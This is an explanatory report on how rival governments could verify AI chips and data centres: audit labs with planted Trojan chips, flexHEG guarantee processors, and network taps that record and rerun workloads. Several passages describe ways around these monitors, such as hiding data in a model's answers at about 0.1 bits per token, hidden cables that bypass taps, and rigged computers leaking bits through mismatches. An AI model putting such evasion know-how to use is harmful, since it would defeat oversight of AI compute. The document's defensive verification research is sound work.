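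A lab may be able to recognise altered chips without examining their circuits, for example by reading a chip's serial number and finding that it isn't in the register. The register would therefore have to list the altered chips under ordinary-looking numbers, and their date codes and packaging would have to match too. Giving each lab different alterations would discourage labs from copying each other's results. Thompson and colleagues suggest sometimes sending out more than one test material in the same round for much the same reason.

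The workshop did not settle what should happen if a lab misses a planted chip. A simple rule would disqualify any lab that misses more than an agreed number. If three misses out of 30 were allowed, a lab that overlooks 5% of alterations would have a 6% chance of being disqualified, while one that overlooks 20% would have a 12% chance of passing. A stricter limit would disqualify more unreliable labs, but also more reliable ones. By the bound calculated earlier, even a perfect score would show only that the lab probably misses fewer than 10% of alterations like the planted ones.

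### Reporting before anyone sees the answers

In chemistry trials, a lab must report by a deadline and cannot correct or withdraw its result afterwards. Thompson and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that a trial should test every part of the work, including the calculation and the final check. Under this rule, Singapore's 89.9% would have stood. A chip audit could allow corrections as long as the first result stayed on record, so that both governments could see what had changed and when.

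Each of the three labs would put its findings and images in a file, add a long random number and publish a commitment, which is a code calculated from the file. The labs would do this rather than send their results straight to an organiser, who might leak them. The finding may be a single word such as "clean", and without the random number an outsider could guess the word, calculate its code and compare it with the published one. Once all three commitments were public, the labs would reveal their files. Anyone with access to a file could then recalculate its code to check that the lab had not changed it.

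This prevents a lab from changing its answer after seeing the others' results, but two labs could still agree on an answer beforehand. A lab could also refuse to reveal its file, in which case the governments might treat its chips as untested and send replacements from the reserve to another lab. They would then have to pay for the work twice.

The designer would probably object most to releasing images, since a complete set would help a competitor copy the security module. In the example, both governments' analysts can study the images in a guarded room but cannot take copies away. Full images of other parts of the chip stay sealed unless a dispute requires them. These restrictions limit leaks but also exclude outside researchers, who might notice something all three labs missed, as happened with the German images.

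### One laboratory reports an anomaly

Suppose the labs reveal their files and all three have caught every planted chip. The supplier's lab and the third-country lab report nothing else, but the buyer's lab also reports an extra logic cell in chip 6,482, which is not on the supplier's sealed list of altered chips. There are at least three possible explanations: dirt on the chip, a real Trojan, or a false report by the buyer's lab.

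Baker and colleagues recommend responding to ambiguous evidence in stages, starting with a request for clarification. This would preferably go through a standing commission of experts from both sides, as studies of arms control have found such commissions useful. Analysts from all three labs compare the image of the extra cell with the same spot on the other 299 chips. If they agree that it shows a speck of dust, the inquiry can stop.

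If the labs disagree, the referee lab needs something to examine. The buyer's lab should therefore have stopped work on chip 6,482 as soon as it saw the extra cell, sealed the partly dismantled chip, and continued with the rest. It could not have called in observers at that point, because the other labs would have learned what to look for before committing to their own results. The referee can now clean the surface and photograph it again to check whether the extra cell is a circuit or just dirt, which would probably move or disappear.

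If the extra cell is still there, the supplier may claim that the buyer's lab swapped the chip. Adding a logic cell to a finished chip would be very hard, so the lab would have needed a chip that a factory had made with the change. The protocol itself creates a supply of such chips, and a dishonest lab could use one as false evidence. The factory would therefore have to account for every altered chip it made, including spares and rejects.

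The reserve provides a check that does not depend on chip 6,482. The referee can open reserve chips and photograph only the spot where the extra cell appeared, which is much quicker than examining the whole module. Finding one altered chip among 300 is consistent, at 95% confidence, with between 1 and about 180 altered chips in the whole batch, and the most likely number is about 33. If there are 33, checking 300 reserve chips would give a 63% chance of finding another, and checking all 1,000 would give a 97% chance.

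A second chip with the same extra cell would be strong evidence that the problem began before the chips reached the buyer's lab. But if the referee finds nothing in all 1,000, it will have destroyed another $30 million worth of chips without settling the dispute. That result would make it unlikely that more than about 0.3% of the remaining chips were altered, but it would not rule out a Trojan in a handful of them or prove that the buyer's lab had lied.

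The governments could then move to what Baker and colleagues call a focused investigation, for instance by tracing the silicon wafer that chip 6,482 came from and examining other chips cut from it. They could also allow more intrusive checks, first by the supplier's own engineers and only later by foreign inspectors with access to the design files. In an emergency, the party under suspicion might have to switch off some of its computers during the investigation. A pause would be much less disruptive in this example, because the chips are still in a warehouse, than if the buyer had already installed them and had to shut down part of a data centre.

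Baker and colleagues also list the option of a partial penalty, which could deter a state from committing a series of violations that are each too ambiguous to prove. Under a hardware testing protocol, the supplier might refund part of the price and accept a larger sample from its next batch. But an innocent supplier would be penalized for something it had not done, and a buyer might invent anomalies to get a discount.

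### False alarms

Honest mistakes could cause almost as much trouble. Suppose that, after human review, a lab wrongly reports an anomaly in one clean chip out of every 1,000. An audit of 300 clean chips then has a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26

With ten such audits a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 95%. If either government could treat a single report as proof of a violation, the agreement might collapse within a year. It should therefore state that one lab's report starts an investigation and that only a confirmed anomaly counts against the batch. If the referee wrongly confirmed one false alarm in 20, the yearly chance of a false verdict would fall to about 14%.

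The same rule makes the referee powerful. A government that controlled it could make it dismiss any real Trojan as dirt, or confirm a Trojan where there was only dirt. Choosing the referee by lot after a dispute began would make bribery harder, since nobody would know in advance which lab to approach. However, very few labs can examine an advanced chip, and three of them would already have taken part in the audit. The two governments might not find a fourth that they both accepted.

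## Can rivals verify without an auditor they both trust?

If two governments cannot find a laboratory that both accept, they might still be able to verify without one. Some researchers propose replacing the auditor with a device that both governments trust. Others suggest that the governments each use equipment they made themselves and compare the results. Baker and colleagues propose combining several independent sources of evidence, including people, so that neither government depends on any single source.

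These proposals are mostly about what AI chips do after installation, such as whether a data centre is secretly training a powerful model. They still raise the old question of whether hardware can be trusted, because the monitoring equipment contains chips too.

### Building the auditor into the chip

In theory, a neutral inspector could visit an AI developer and report only whether it had followed the rules. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) consider it extremely difficult to find an inspector that all the major powers would trust, so they propose a device to do the job, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG).

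A flexHEG adds a second chip, the guarantee processor, to each AI chip or small group of AI chips. All data and instructions going to and from the AI chip pass through this processor, so it can sign a statement about the work without revealing the model, for example that training used less than an agreed amount of computation. Both chips sit inside a sealed enclosure. If someone tries to open it, a mechanism erases the secret key that signs the statements and may also disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

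The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, such as by blocking a forbidden training run. It might require new firmware every three months and stop the AI chip if the owner did not install it. A government that feared a kill switch in the H20 would see this as another one, though a declared one. Petrie and colleagues suggest that several states would have to approve each change to the rules, so that no government could rewrite them alone. Governments could also choose a version that can verify but not enforce.

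Both governments would have to trust the guarantee processor and its enclosure. Publishing the design would help, but experts can still miss a subtle weakness. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point to long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two published encryption standards. They think a joint design would be safer, because engineers from each side would have to justify every choice to the other.

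If the governments could not work together even on that, each bloc could make its own guarantee processor to the same specification. All data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise the cost of the security system from 5% to 10% of the cost of the AI chip. But the part that compares the outputs would still need an enclosure that both blocs trusted, so Aarne and Petrie suggest placing one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

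A sound design also needs honest manufacture. Aarne and Petrie would put inspectors from each bloc in the factories, send chips to testing sites at random, and test perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If an attacker has altered *n* devices, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance of catching an attacker is 63% if 1,000 devices have been altered, about 10% if 100 have, and 0.1% if only one has. Sampling at this rate therefore gives some protection against secret training, which needs many chips, but almost none against model theft, which may need only one compromised device. Aarne and Petrie also suggest doing the most expensive imaging on only part of the sample. If the lab imaged a tenth of it, and only imaging could reveal the alteration, the chance of catching an attacker with 1,000 altered devices would fall to about 10%.

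Petrie and colleagues expect the physical security and the verification software to take several years to develop. Even a perfect flexHEG could not always determine what a calculation was for. If a user ran a model to look for flaws in software, for example, the device could not detect whether the user meant to repair or exploit them.

### Comparing outputs instead of trusting chips

Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that researchers should largely stop trying to make advanced chips that two rival states can both trust. Three decades of work on nuclear instruments produced little hardware that rivals both trust, and some hardware Trojans leave almost nothing for a lab to find. In one demonstration, researchers created a Trojan by changing only the distribution of dopants, the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties. They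 added no circuits and left the layout unchanged.

In Cankaya's design, each government relies on processors that it made itself. Simple optical parts, which both governments can inspect, control which device receives what information. Suppose that an American company operates a data centre and the Chinese government is the relying party. The system would then work as follows:

1. A user's question reaches the data centre through an optical fibre, and the model's answer leaves the same way. A Chinese network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable, calculates a cryptographic commitment to each group of data packets. It does not interpret what the packets contain.
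2. The commitments go to the Chinese government over a separate fibre. A splitter, which in its simplest form is two strands of glass fused together, gives the American operator a copy of the signal. The operator recalculates the commitments from its own record of the traffic, which confirms that the tap sent nothing else.
3. A dishonest tap could still hide a message in the timing or wavelength of its light. American equipment therefore converts the signal to electricity and back into fresh light, and can also change the timing. Another splitter lets Chinese equipment confirm that the Americans did not alter the commitments.
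4. The operator keeps the traffic, along with a manifest stating what each part of it was.
5. Later, the Chinese government picks some of the commitments at random and challenges the operator to produce the traffic behind them. The operator feeds that traffic into isolated computers inside the American site.
6. Each government has its own computer there. Both computers check that the traffic matches the commitments and the manifest, rerun the model's calculation, and check whether the rules allowed that use.
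7. The computers compare their verdicts, and the system releases a result only if they agree. If all is well, the result may contain nothing beyond the commitments that China already had.

Rerunning a large model takes AI accelerators, which neither government can vouch for. Each government's computer would therefore give an accelerator the question but not the answer that the operator claims the model produced, so that an accelerator with a Trojan could not simply copy it. The computer itself would then compare the accelerator's answer with the claimed one.

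If the operator cannot produce traffic that matches a commitment, it fails the check. Other discrepancies are more ambiguous. If a rerun gives a different answer, the operator may have lied about the calculation, or the equipment may have malfunctioned. Cankaya wants the governments to agree on an investigation procedure in advance but does not specify one. The governments would also need to limit the number of faults they tolerate, because a rigged Chinese computer could send one bit of information back to China with each deliberate mismatch.

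The relying party can check a random sample of records instead of all of them. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that if 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of hitting at least one, however many records there are. The mathematics is the same as for sampling chips, except that checking a record does not destroy it. Both methods are likely to miss very rare problems. If only one record in a million were false, 3,200 challenges would have a 0.3% chance of finding one.

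### Hiding data in a model's answers

The June 2026 paper by Cankaya and colleagues works out the recording stage in more detail, using a gateway on the links between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway replaces parts of each packet where an operator could hide a message, such as arbitrary connection numbers. Both governments help generate the replacement numbers through a joint coin flip, so neither can use them as a code. The gateway is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving the data centre without a record, but it cannot directly stop the work itself.

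The largest remaining leak is in the model's answers. Small differences in a computer's arithmetic can change which word a model chooses next, so a rerun has to tolerate some mismatches. A dishonest operator could use that tolerance to hide data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). For 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that gives:

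200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, an operator could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, in which the data centre runs at full capacity and the operator controls every answer. An operator who faked hardware failures at the normal rate could send only about 1,000 bits a day, which is enough for a short message but far too slow for a model.

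The leak would shrink towards zero if the operator made every calculation exactly repeatable. In an online discussion, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, one critic called this a "re-engineering nightmare" that would slow honest and forbidden work alike and drive both onto unmonitored hardware. Someone replied that computers already give identical results under fixed conditions. Cankaya and colleagues note that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has released software that makes a leading model's calculations repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed. This answers only part of the objection, because they use it as evidence about running finished models, and the critic's objection also covered training.

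Nobody has yet tested the gateway in hardware. A software simulation handled about 39 million bits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion, roughly 2,500 times as many. Cankaya and colleagues say that existing network equipment already does similar work at full speed. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

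### Guards, cables and hidden data centres

Cross-checking removes the need for a neutral auditor and for a chip that both governments trust. The American operator can tolerate a Chinese tap because it can check everything the tap sends out. The Chinese government can tolerate American accelerators because its own tap has made a fixed record of what went into and out of them.

Both governments still have to trust the building's physical security. The record is complete only if all traffic passes through the taps, and the operator could get round them with a hidden cable, a radio signal or a signal sent along the power lines. Cankaya therefore assumes continuous monitoring of the site's perimeter, of everyone who enters, and of the devices they touch. This security is awkward because the guards have to stop the building's owner from secretly communicating with its own computers. Correct installation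 also matters, because a tap on the wrong fibre would produce accurate commitments to the wrong traffic.

Each government also needs chips that it can trust independently. Cankaya's rule is that a government should distrust any processor its own country did not make and assemble, even after inspecting it. The United States and China can both make simple chips, but a country without a chip industry would have to rely on an ally's.

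Neither flexHEGs nor taps can monitor a data centre that the relying party does not know about. Cankaya and colleagues leave that problem out of their paper. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, suggests that governments could detect a hidden facility with computing power equal to about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. But it acknowledges that this figure comes from a single analysis and that active concealment needs more study. It does not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

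Smuggled chips have no formal sales records, and governments may refuse to let rivals into military data centres. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists both among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. Barnett suggests that if governments could not trust any monitoring system, they could, as a last resort, switch off their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that the chips had no power. That would be much easier to verify than what a running chip was calculating, but the owners would lose all the chips' economic value.

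### Asking people as well as machines

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification:

- security features built into AI chips
- taps on the network between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They count flexHEGs as a kind of network tap, so their plan could include the devices described above. They expect that determined states could get around the layers that depend on hardware until research advances substantially. The layers that depend on people could provide some assurance with little preparation.

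A large AI project employs many people, and any of them might talk. Suppose that whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence each had an independent 40% chance of exposing a violation. The chance that at least one would succeed is:

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%

This is probably too optimistic, because the three sources are not fully independent. If a government gave the secret work to a few loyal employees, none of them might report it, an interviewer might not catch them lying, and a foreign agency might find nobody to recruit. A power meter does not depend on anyone's loyalty, so adding one could improve the odds of detection more than adding another human source.

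A government can collect its own intelligence without the other side's permission. It may also find its own agencies easier to believe than a foreign lab, because they work for it. But it often cannot show their evidence to other governments, and agencies it trusts can still be wrong, as US agencies were about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion.

### Research that both countries could believe

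Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of twelve Chinese and Western researchers, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* through the Safe AI Forum on 24 November 2026. They discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which correspond roughly to checks by people, cryptographic evidence, and monitoring equipment in data centres. They treat these approaches as complementary, which puts them closer to Baker and colleagues than to anyone who would rely on a single device.

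Shih and colleagues also discuss how the two countries could develop verification methods through research that both trust. If American engineers built a monitoring device alone, Chinese officials would have to examine the finished product for backdoors. Chinese engineers who had helped choose its parts and had attacked early versions would know much more about it. Britain and Norway developed their nuclear instruments this way.

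Some Chinese researchers also want more than assurances. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong calls for safety tests that outsiders can repeat, and argues that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or its data. Cankaya is more cautious, suggesting that such proofs could later replace the shared evaluation computers if the proofs mature.

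The planned US-China channel for AI incidents is much less demanding than verification. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that it would cover incidents that threaten national security. Notification alone would not let either country check whether the other had failed to report one.

### Two pilots

Two companies are testing parts of these systems. One of them, the hardware engineering firm Amodo, is fitting network taps to a rack of H200 chips and rerunning samples of the work to check the results. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* also mentions work on measuring power use and on wiping a chip's memory in a way that others can confirm.

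The startup Lucid Computing is adding monitoring equipment to two servers, each with eight H100s, at a government-funded research institute in Europe. The servers will run real work during the tests. The company's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets out three claims to check: where the chips are, how the institute uses them, and which model they have loaded.

The institute will attack the system and write the test plan without showing it to Lucid beforehand. The two agreed to settle the rules for publication before testing starts and to publish failures as well as successes. This is better than letting a company choose its own tests, but a rival would want more, since a European institute is not trying to cheat Lucid on behalf of a hostile government. Beijing would have more reason to believe the results if Chinese engineers had carried out some of the attacks.

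Neither company appears to have published test results yet. Lucid has given itself 18 months, and one of its targets is to estimate computing work from power use with an error of no more than 10%. That would be useful on 16 chips, but on a cluster of 100,000, a consistent 10% error could hide the work of 10,000 chips, about as many as in the hidden facility that *How to Catch a GPU* suggests governments could detect.

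Lucid's pilot will also not settle whether Cankaya's design works. The pilot relies partly on security features built into commercial chips, which Cankaya would not trust for verification between rivals, and it does not keep a copy of all traffic. Lucid Computing says that the system is not good enough for a treaty and that nobody has worked out how to scale it to 100,000 chips.

The wider field has similar gaps. According to Lucid, a status report by Amodo found significant progress on the algorithms for checking AI work but rated several practical tasks as not on track. These included securing the computers that rerun the work, confirming that taps are correctly installed, and auditing physical security. Attempts to defeat the rerunning systems had not begun.

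### The work left for a laboratory

All of these approaches would still need hardware audit labs, but for different amounts of work.

| Approach | What labs would examine | Who has to believe them |
|---|---|---|
| flexHEGs | Guarantee processors and enclosures, from the design to samples of finished devices | Both governments |
| Cross-checking | Splitters and other optical parts | Both governments |
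| Cross-checking | Each government's own processors | Only that government |
| Layered evidence | The monitoring hardware in use, and any chips that an informant identifies | Depends on the hardware |

FlexHEGs would leave labs the most work. A guarantee processor should be easier to audit than an AI accelerator, because its design would be public and engineers could keep it simple. But labs would have to check samples for as long as factories kept making the devices, and both governments would have to accept the findings. The governments would therefore still need something like the nine-step protocol, or the neutral authorities that others have proposed for chip manufacturing.

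Cross-checking would limit the shared work to parts that either government could examine with a microscope. Cankaya suggests making these parts easy to remove, so that an inspector could pick one without notice and take it to a lab. Each government could also take its own sample, and neither lab would need access to a secret chip design. Each government would do the harder audits, those of processors, at home, where it has to convince only itself.

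With layered evidence, the amount of laboratory work depends on how much the governments rely on hardware. A lab could be particularly useful for following up tips. If a whistleblower reported an extra circuit at a specific spot in a batch of chips, a lab could examine that spot instead of searching the entire chip.

None of this would have settled the H20 dispute, because cross-checking can show only what a chip has calculated, and Beijing feared what the chip might do on command. The proposal by Cankaya and colleagues does not limit hidden messages coming into the data centre, so someone could hide a shutdown command in an ordinary user's question. The taps would record the question but would not stop the chip from obeying the command. A government worried about this would still have to examine the accelerator or buy a different one.
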